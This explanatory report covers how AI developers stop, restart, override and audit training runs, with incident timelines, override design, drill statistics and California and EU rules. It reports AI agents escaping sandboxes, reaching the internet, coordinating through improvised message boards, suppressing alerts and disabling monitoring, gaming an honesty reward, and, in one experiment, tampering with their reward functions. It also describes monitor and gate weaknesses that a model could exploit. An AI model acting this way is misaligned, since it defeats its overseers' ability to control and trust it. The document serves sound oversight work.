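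When AI agents operate most of a run, people can't check every step, so software should handle the routine checks. OpenAI's research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of a human researcher, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, though people still make decisions such as whether to scale up or pause a system. Jarmak recommends giving agents more authority for one type of action at a time and always requiring approval for some actions. An agent that has restarted a hundred runs without trouble has earned more freedom to restart runs, but that record is little evidence that it should be allowed to edit a grader. Staff should also operate some runs themselves so they can still recognise when one looks wrong.

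In an emergency, work that reduces the danger shouldn't have to wait for the usual checks. Anyone can stop the run. For other urgent work, such as moving a safety monitor to a new machine, one authorised person can issue a one-hour override that states the action and the reason. The usual checks should apply again before training resumes, because by then the time pressure comes mostly from the schedule.

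## Stopping, changing and restarting a run

A rule that lets anyone stop a run only helps if someone uses it. In September 2026, a training run at OpenAI continued for about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged an alert about it.

The time between a deviation and the end of a run has four parts, and a long delay in any one of them can make the whole response slow. Detection lasts until a monitor or a person raises an alert. Acknowledgement lasts until somebody confirms having seen it. The decision lasts until somebody chooses whether to stop the run or let it continue, and the halt lasts from that choice until the run has stopped.

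Software is usually better than people at detection because it can check everything a model writes, at any hour, although it finds only what its designers set it to look for. It is also better at halting, because a person would have to find and shut down many machines. Acknowledgement is necessary only where a person has to act. A paging system can repeat an alert or call a deputy, but it can't make anyone understand the problem. People add the most when making the decision, which is also where they lose the most time.

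### The incident of 20 September

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* gives these times for the sandbox breach of 20 September 2026:

| Part of the response | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitoring system raised an alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| Acknowledgement | A person acknowledged it | 3 minutes |
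| Decision and halt | The automatic stop did not work, and engineers stopped the run by hand | About 2.5 hours |

Detection and acknowledgement took at most 18 of roughly 168 minutes, so about 90% of the delay came after a person knew about the alert. A perfect monitor would have saved only 15 minutes.

The published times don't show how long the decision and the halt each took, but the confusion OpenAI described suggests that the decision accounted for much of the time. If staff read the failed stop as a sign that the run was acceptable, a clearer status message would have helped, such as "Automatic stop requested at 14:02, run still active."

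Acknowledging an alert can cancel some automatic stops before anyone has decided what to do about the run. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a run pauses if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. In this incident, somebody acknowledged the alert after three minutes. That would have switched off a timer of this kind, and the run could then have continued for as long as the reviewer hesitated. The press accounts don't explain why the automatic stop failed, so this may not be what happened. It would be safer to let the timer run until somebody records a decision.

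According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and although monitoring detected it on this occasion, detection wasn't enough. A safety case that relies on monitoring should also state the measured time the company takes to stop a run after an alert. A developer can measure this by setting off an alert on a harmless job, without warning the staff on call, and timing all four parts.

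### The 30-minute rule and the 35-second limit

When this happened, OpenAI already had its August rule, which gives paged staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is a false alarm or else pause the activity. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.

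The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue, so staff who are unsure should pause it. If the September alert had the highest priority, which seems likely for unapproved internet access, the deadline for a pause came 27 minutes after the acknowledgement, and the run stopped about two hours after the deadline.

Paging three teams may be part of the difficulty, because each can assume that another is deciding. The page should name one person to decide, and a deputy who takes over if that person doesn't answer. The starting point of the first 30 minutes matters too. OpenAI counts from when its system detects the activity, so a monitor that misses something for a day and then reports it promptly still meets the target.

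In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which added the 35-second limit on the halt. The table compares the arrangements, using the limit values for the August rule.

| Arrangement | Until the alert | From alert to halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September, as it happened | Up to 15 min | About 153 min | About 168 min |
| August rule | 30 min | 30 min, plus the time to halt the run | More than 60 min |
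| August rule with Control Room | 30 min | 30 min 35 s | About 61 min |
| September's monitor, connected directly to Control Room | Up to 15 min | 35 s | About 16 min |

Control Room makes the halt fast and reliable, but it doesn't help a team decide whether to halt. If staff had spent two and a half hours deciding on 20 September, a 35-second halt would have made almost no difference to the total time. The much shorter time in the last row comes from removing the human decision. This is technically possible, since Raj reports that a monitoring system can send the termination request itself, but the model would still have up to 16 minutes to act.

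In August, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in described work on a system to end evaluations when paged staff don't respond. The company says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% applies only to inference, and the figure varies widely between jobs. If the invented bug-fixing run uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chip-hours for inference, monitoring would add about 12,000 chip-hours, or 12% of the whole budget.

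That is a lot of computing power to use on one part of the response. Doubling its spending to halve the detection time would have shortened OpenAI's response on 20 September by at most seven and a half minutes, less than 5% of the total. Keeping to the 30-minute deadline would have cut the response from about 168 minutes to 45, a reduction of 73%, and required no extra computing power. Nobody could have kept to the deadline without an alert, but once a monitor works reasonably well, practising the decision is probably more worthwhile than making the monitor faster.

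### Stopping first and deciding afterwards

After its own models had reached real systems during evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that checks a model's actions before they run. If the classifier detects that the model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This reverses the usual order, in which a person reviews the problem before stopping the run. The person still has to judge what happened, but the model can't continue the task in the meantime.

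OpenAI offers customers a monitor that can also stop an agent's work, but it reviews actions asynchronously, so it may intervene only after a harmful action has happened. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions and explains that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, not that the agent disobeyed. Developers could treat stops in training the same way, because people will hesitate to order a stop if it implies that a team did something wrong.

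Whether to stop before a person has decided depends on the cost of a false alarm. Let F be the cost of pausing a run that was fine, H the harm that a pause prevents if the alarm is real, and p the chance that it is real. Pausing immediately is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + H).

If a reinforcement learning run uses 1,000 chips, and reviewing an alert and restarting the run takes an hour, a false alarm wastes 1,000 chip-hours. If the company would give up 50,000 chip-hours to prevent the harm a model might do in that hour, the run should pause automatically as long as at least one alarm in 50 is real. For pretraining on 50,000 chips, a person should decide before the run is paused, because an hour's pause uses up 50,000 chip-hours and a model that can't use tools does very little harm while somebody investigates.

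In reinforcement learning, unlike in evaluations, automatic stops can affect what the model learns. If every stopped episode earns a low score, the model may learn to evade the classifier instead of avoiding the behaviour it detects. Anthropic modified its classifier for use in training to avoid encouraging this. Leaving stopped episodes out of the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an escape that the classifier missed could still earn a high score.

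### Warnings that did not reach the right people

A deadline helps only if the alert reaches someone who can interpret it. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

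Another chance to stop came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board. According to the technical report, on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation, or at least did not consider it necessary. After the incident on 5 July, staff fixed the weaknesses they had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

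Each of these responses is understandable on its own. Suspicious network activity looks fairly normal in an evaluation that asks a model to hack something, and the July incident began with a service outage, which looks like a reliability problem. Someone with all three reports would have been much more likely to see that agents in separate runs kept finding ways to communicate.

Nobody with all the relevant information was deciding whether to stop the run, so a faster stop button would not have helped. Software could have helped by attaching every alert, including those staff had dismissed, to the model and environment concerned and showing the whole list to the next responder. A rule could also send repeated alerts to someone more senior, but it would have to cover a long enough period. A rule that covered only the previous 30 days would have missed the connection between the late May observation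 and the June alert, which were about 32 days apart.

OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. It is writing a protocol that defines which signs staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between runs. It also specifies which teams must respond and who decides about pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and restoring service. The changes are sensible, but they are plans from August, and the confusion on 20 September came less than a month later.

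### Who approves a restart

One person should be able to stop a run, but a restart needs more scrutiny, because by then everyone is behind schedule. The restart on 7 July shows the risk. Staff had repaired the faults they knew about, but OpenAI says it did not yet understand the broader implications of what the agents had been doing. Staff can close one route without knowing why models were looking for a route or whether they will find another.

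OpenAI was more careful after the break-in, when it reviewed the paused research jobs one by one. It first restored a more limited way of running code, fairly quickly. Some jobs went ahead under the new controls, and others needed changes first. As of 18 August, many jobs involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

Resuming one job at a time is slow, but it exposes only a few jobs if the new controls have a gap. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because it needed the results to decide what to do about its other work. However, some safety work deliberately provokes bad behaviour and needs the strictest containment.

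The September pause was broader, covering all training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. To end it, the company required proof that the gap was closed and further attacks on the system by its own testers. A gate could check for signed evidence of both. A statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) gives a looser condition, that work would resume "only when we are confident" about additional safeguards. A program can't test for confidence, so a run plan would have to name the person who must be confident before work resumes.

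This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company expects more. Pausing should therefore be an ordinary, rehearsed part of a run plan, which would specify in advance which monitors and logs stay on during a pause and who approves the return. The approvers could depend on why the run stopped. For the invented bug-fixing run, the rules might be:

| Reason for the stop | Evidence needed to restart | Approver |
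|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | The checkpoint loads and the network test passes | None |
| False alarm | A written explanation of what set it off | Safety lead |
| Breach with a known cause | Someone outside the team has tested the repair | Research lead and safety lead |
| Breach with an unknown cause | None would be sufficient | Nobody, until staff find the cause |
| Unwanted behaviour learned in training | An earlier checkpoint without the behaviour, and corrected tasks | Research lead and safety lead |

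A team can restore access in stages, starting with strict controls and relaxing them later. When OpenAI found new kinds of failure in a long-running model that employees were using, it paused their access. Before restoring limited access, it built evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the first controls were deliberately conservative and that OpenAI later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

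OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. How reassuring this is depends on how much employees used the model. As a rule of thumb, if n independent sessions pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 1,000 sessions without a failure, for example, the rate could still be about one in 333.

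### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Sometimes a model has already learned something it shouldn't have by the time its environment is safe again. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The behavior had spread from training tasks that did mention one. The model was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers.

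Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning by going back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, and it changed the training environments. Changing the environments alone would have left the model with the behaviour, at least for a while, and if the company had only gone back to the checkpoint, the model would probably have learned the behaviour again from the same environments.

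A rollback also requires a checkpoint from before the problem began. Problems usually begin before anyone notices them, so the team has to test earlier checkpoints until it finds one without the problem. If it saved checkpoints only once a week, it may have to discard up to a week of good training as well. Deleting old checkpoints saves storage, but repeating the lost training can cost more than the storage would have.

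OpenAI went further after the September incident and decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal already penalised the behaviour correctly. The decision was cautious, because penalising a behaviour doesn't prove that the model has lost the tendency towards it. The model was also for internal research, which made it easier to give up than one that customers were waiting for.

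An experiment by Anthropic suggests that bad habits learned in training can become serious. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model misbehaved less. Such controlled evidence is rare in this field, but this was an extreme case because every environment was faulty. The experiment doesn't show how much harm three days of training on a mostly sound mix would have done.

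### Freezing changes

Unlike a rollback, which deals with what a model has learned, a freeze stops people from changing what it learns from. Anthropic imposed a month-long freeze in April 2026, partly because of the backlog of unvetted environments and partly because it had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. It traced this to several misconfigurations, which pointed to wider problems in code that had become messy over time.

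During the freeze, staff rebuilt the software and the review process. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before staff could use it in another training run.

The review flagged more than 10% of the environments, a high proportion given that they were already in use for training. Without a freeze, reviewers might never have got a reliable figure, because environments could have changed after passing review. The recertification is just as important, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

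A freeze is mostly a temporary fix for a review backlog. Suppose teams create 100 environments a week and reviewers can vet 80. In a four-week freeze, reviewers can clear a backlog of 320. Once the freeze ends, the backlog grows by 20 a week and is back to 320 after 16 weeks, unless the company hires reviewers, improves its tools or creates fewer environments.

Anthropic improved its tools but still had to pause higher-risk environments for several weeks in the summer. At the end of August, some were waiting for human review and others for a better classifier. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

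### Designing an override

A plan can stop fitting a run even though nothing dangerous has happened. If a change falls outside the approved envelope and will apply for the rest of the run, the team needs an amendment to the plan. If a check gives the wrong result in one case, an override is quicker than an amendment. An override is an authorised, recorded decision to proceed even though a check did not pass, whereas a bypass gets past the check without authorisation.

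Suppose the bug-fixing run has reached its evaluation. The gate refuses to start because the hash of the tests doesn't match the approved version. The evaluation team has corrected a spelling mistake in one question. An override might contain:

- **Scope:** evaluation of this checkpoint only, with this version of the tests; all other checks still apply
- **Reason:** one spelling correction, with a comparison of the two versions attached
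- **Approvers:** the evaluation lead and the safety lead, by name
- **Expiry:** after 24 hours or when the evaluation ends, whichever comes first
- **Review:** someone from another team, within three working days

Overrides should be recorded under people's names, because a shared account or a job title makes it hard to find out later who decided. The person who requests an override shouldn't also approve it.

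The reason for overriding a check should explain why the check is wrong or why waiting would be more dangerous than proceeding, so a deadline is not a sufficient reason. A menu of standard reasons is quick to use but produces poor records, as hospitals found when staff gave only "barcode won't scan" for most overrides of their medicine scanners. Attaching the evidence takes a few minutes longer but gives the reviewer something to check.

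When an override expires, the gate should start blocking again, and the team should have to reapply if it needs more time. An override with no end date in effect amends the plan without being approved as an amendment. The expiry also has to suit the work, since a one-hour override for a 20-hour evaluation will only lead to a string of hurried renewals.

At first, the later review should cover every override, including those after which nothing went wrong, because a reckless decision often turns out fine. The reviewer checks whether the stated reason was true and whether the run stayed within the scope. If the same override is repeatedly justified, the gate team should correct the rule. If reviewers regularly find the reasons poor, the approvers are too lenient, and relaxing the rule would make things worse.

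Some checks should allow no override. For example, if the safety lead has refused to sign the safety case, letting somebody else override that decision would make the refusal merely advisory. AI agents shouldn't be able to override any check, even when they work through the account of someone who can.

Letting a run continue after a high-priority alert should also count as an override. On 20 September, this rule would have required someone at OpenAI to sign a time-limited statement explaining why the run could continue. Stopping the run would have required no paperwork, which helps when people are confused about what to do.

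## Showing afterwards that the plan was followed

After the hypothetical bug-fixing run ends, someone has to judge whether it followed its plan. That person might be the safety lead, an auditor or a regulator, and probably wasn't present during the run. The team's own statement that it followed the plan is only a self-check. Better evidence comes from records the team couldn't edit and from tests of whether the gate would have stopped a deviation.

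### Comparing the records

The reviewer needs the plan, the gate's log of what it permitted and refused, and the scheduler's log of which job used which chips and when. These need to be compared, because each can look correct on its own even when something went wrong. For example, if the gate's log shows that it permitted training at 14:00 on Wednesday, but the scheduler's log shows the training program using 1,000 chips from 11:00, then either a clock is wrong or training began three hours before the gate permitted it.

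The reviewer checks that every change of state recorded in the gate's log is a transition in the plan, and that the evidence for it still matches its hash. The reviewer then checks that every period of chip use falls within a valid permission for the step being run.

The log should also show how each refusal was resolved. Suppose it contains 14 refusals. In nine cases the team repeated a test and passed, in two it withdrew the request, and in two it obtained an override. In the last case the step ran with no new evidence and no override. The reviewer should treat that as a bypass until somebody shows otherwise. The reviewer also checks the scope and expiry of the two overrides against the scheduler's records. If an override lasted 24 hours and the evaluation ran for 31, the last seven hours were unauthorised.

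Finally, the reviewer looks for computing power that no approved job explains. A cluster of 2,000 chips provides 480,000 chip-hours in ten days, which might break down like this:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Bug-fixing run | 104,600 |
| Other registered jobs | 331,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 41,900 |
| Unexplained | 2,500 |

The unexplained hours are only about 0.5% of the total, but they are half of what the plan allows for the whole evaluation. They may come from crashed jobs, rounding in the meters, or an unapproved test. How much a reviewer can tolerate depends on what someone could do with the unexplained hours, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule.

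*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same method and calls it compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the registry, and the data centre then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. The paper applies the method to very large training runs, which are hard to hide in so few chip-hours. An unapproved evaluation is much easier to hide, so a developer's internal accounts have to leave fewer chip-hours unaccounted for.

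Matching totals for chip use don't show that the chips were used for the approved work. The training episodes that exposed Claude's chain of thought to the reward function would have looked normal in any scheduler's log. To find such a fault, the reviewer has to read a sample of the stored grader inputs.

The logs also have to be kept where the run can't tamper with them. Agents at OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). One protection is to include in each log entry the hash of the entry before it, so that changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If the gate sends its latest hash to the auditors every hour, they can detect any later change to the entries that hash covers.

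### Drills and the rule of three

A log without deviations may mean that the gate works, or that nobody tried anything it should have refused. Drills help to distinguish the two by repeating the tests for a new gate once it is in use. Somebody outside the gate team submits harmless jobs that break the plan and counts how many the gate refuses.

The requests should come at unpredictable times and by different routes, including an engineer's account, an AI agent's account and the resumption of a paused job. The tester keeps a sealed list of the requests so the reviewer can later tell drills from real attempts. If a drill on the list doesn't appear in the gate's log, the tester has found a route around the gate, which is worse than one wrong decision.

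Drills can test the reviewer too. Someone can run an unregistered job that uses 500 chip-hours and see whether the reviewer finds it when comparing the records.

Suppose the gate refuses all the drills. Let p be the chance that it wrongly permits one. The chance that it refuses n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

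because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Sixty clean drills support a claim that the gate fails less than 5% of the time, because a gate that failed 5% of the time would get through 60 drills without a failure only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Supporting a claim of less than 1% takes 300 clean drills (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). With one failure in 60 drills, the results support only a claim of less than about 8%.

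The drills need to be independent, so they have to vary in the ways that real deviations do. Software tends to give the same answer to the same request, so 300 identical requests provide little more evidence than one. The count should also start again whenever someone changes the gate in a way that could affect its decisions. At one drill per working day, 300 drills take more than a year, and few gates will stay unchanged for that long.

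The rule also covers only the kinds of deviation in the drills. Suppose the drills include skipped steps, steps in the wrong order and exceeded limits, but not false assumptions, such as assuming that DNS works because a network test passed when the test didn't cover DNS. If false assumptions make up a quarter of real deviations and the gate catches none of them, it misses at least 25% of all deviations, even after 300 drills without a miss. Testing each of the four kinds 60 times would take 240 drills and, if the gate missed none, support a separate 5% limit on the miss rate for each kind.

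Even that provides little information about a model that is looking for a weakness. The rule holds only if future attempts resemble the drills, but a capable model would search for a request that differs from them.

### Internal audit

Whoever compares the records and runs the drills shouldn't report to the people whose run is under review. Many large companies have an internal audit function that examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to AI developers.

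Audits can be divided into three levels. Model-level audits check whether dangerous-capability tests and harmful-output filters work. System-level audits cover logging, access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover board oversight, escalation, release gates and override controls.

To test a release gate, an auditor can look for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a decision, and for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. The auditor can also check cryptographically that the released model is the version that was evaluated. Override controls are mentioned only as an example of what to audit, with no specific test. A reasonable test would be to compare each override with the gate's and scheduler's logs.

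That comparison crosses two of the levels, which is probably unavoidable. Gomez and colleagues point out that governance-level audits are cheap and their findings stay valid longest, but they can fail to reflect the technical facts. Their example is the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who reads only the override forms could also miss the technical facts.

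The choice between in-house and outside auditors involves several trade-offs. The table gives the paper's ratings of how serious each problem is:

| Auditors | Doubts about independence | Gaps in expertise | Security risk | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Mixed | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outside firm | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

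In-house auditors know the systems and can read sensitive logs without the logs leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Auditors who came from a safety team might also have to check controls they recently designed. An outside firm brings experience and looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the company other services. It also needs access to secrets that an AI developer has good reason to guard.

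Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The paper's judgements are not based on any AI company's experience with this mixed arrangement, which also has a weakness that the low ratings don't reflect. If only the in-house auditors may see the most sensitive records, the outside specialists must vouch for the answers they are given to their questions, as METR largely did in its first review of an Anthropic sabotage report.

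Audits can also come too late. High-risk areas typically get one a year, and a frontier developer may have replaced its models and reorganised its teams before the next one. A special review after an incident takes six to eight weeks. Comparing logs is mostly mechanical, so it suits continuous auditing, in which software constantly tests the controls and people investigate the exceptions.

### What California and the EU require

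Breaking a run plan isn't illegal in itself, but California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a much more general document, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The duty covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

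Skipping a network test is therefore illegal only if it also violates the company's framework. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

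A breakout that injures nobody and does less damage than that seems to count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. It is arguable whether the July break-in at Hugging Face qualifies.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. The law doesn't require an outside audit. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

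Under Measure 1.3 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a developer assesses its framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think it isn't following the framework. The assessment lists every lapse and the reason for it. If the lapses could recur, the developer writes a plan to fix them. Under Measure 8.1, someone must also provide the board or a similar body with internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance.

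The Code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on what the model helped to cause:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and stolen weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

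A cyberattack like the one in July fits the five-day category much more easily than it fits California's definition. However, the deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring postpones it. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to start tracking relevant information before an incident, because, it notes, that information is often scattered and may be gone by the time anyone notices one. Developers must also keep incident records for at least five years.

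OpenAI addresses both sets of rules in a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company promises continuing legal and compliance reviews, an assessment at least every 12 months, and a response plan under which staff decide whether an incident is reportable. It also promises to draw up a plan after finding non-adherence, but only "for the EU Code of Practice". The framework mentions outside audits of the company's security, but no outside audits of whether the company follows the framework.

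### When the record is in dispute

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

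These are one side's allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. A complete set of logs ought to settle the part of the dispute that concerns what happened in the company's own test runs. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

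### What outsiders could verify

An outsider who doesn't trust the developer can't rely on its logs alone. Scher and Thiergart consider a harder version of this problem, in which states such as the United States and China check each other's AI development and one of them may be trying to cheat. They conclude that verifying many agreements is probably feasible, but that most of the methods need years of research first. A regulator with the power to enter a company's buildings would have an easier job.

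Counting chips could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. This would give them an independent total for the compute accounts, but the total would exclude chips in data centres they don't know about.

A verifier can check what the chips did by re-running part of the declared work and comparing the results. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 50 at random. If the developer misreported 100 segments, the verifier will almost certainly re-run at least one of them. If it misreported ten, the chance falls to about 40%. The developer has to hand over hashes of all the segments before it learns which ones the verifier will re-run. Reinforcement learning with tools would be harder to re-run, because the result depends on how other software responded at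 the time.

The larger obstacle is finding somewhere to do the re-running. The developer won't want its model and data in the verifier's data centre, and the verifier can't trust the developer's data centre. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

One proposal for evaluations is to use protected areas on chips that run only code both parties have approved. These could show that the model under test is the same one the developer trained or released, without revealing its weights. Simple versions should be available soon, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

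None of these methods was designed to prove that a developer followed a run plan step by step. If the developer deposited a hash of each piece of evidence as the run progressed, an outsider could use the hashes to establish the order of the steps, much as in-toto does, but not whether the evidence was true.

Staff who worked on a run may know whether it followed the approved plan. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. California's SB 53 adds protections for employees who report violations, but only for those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who sees a colleague bypass the gate may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.
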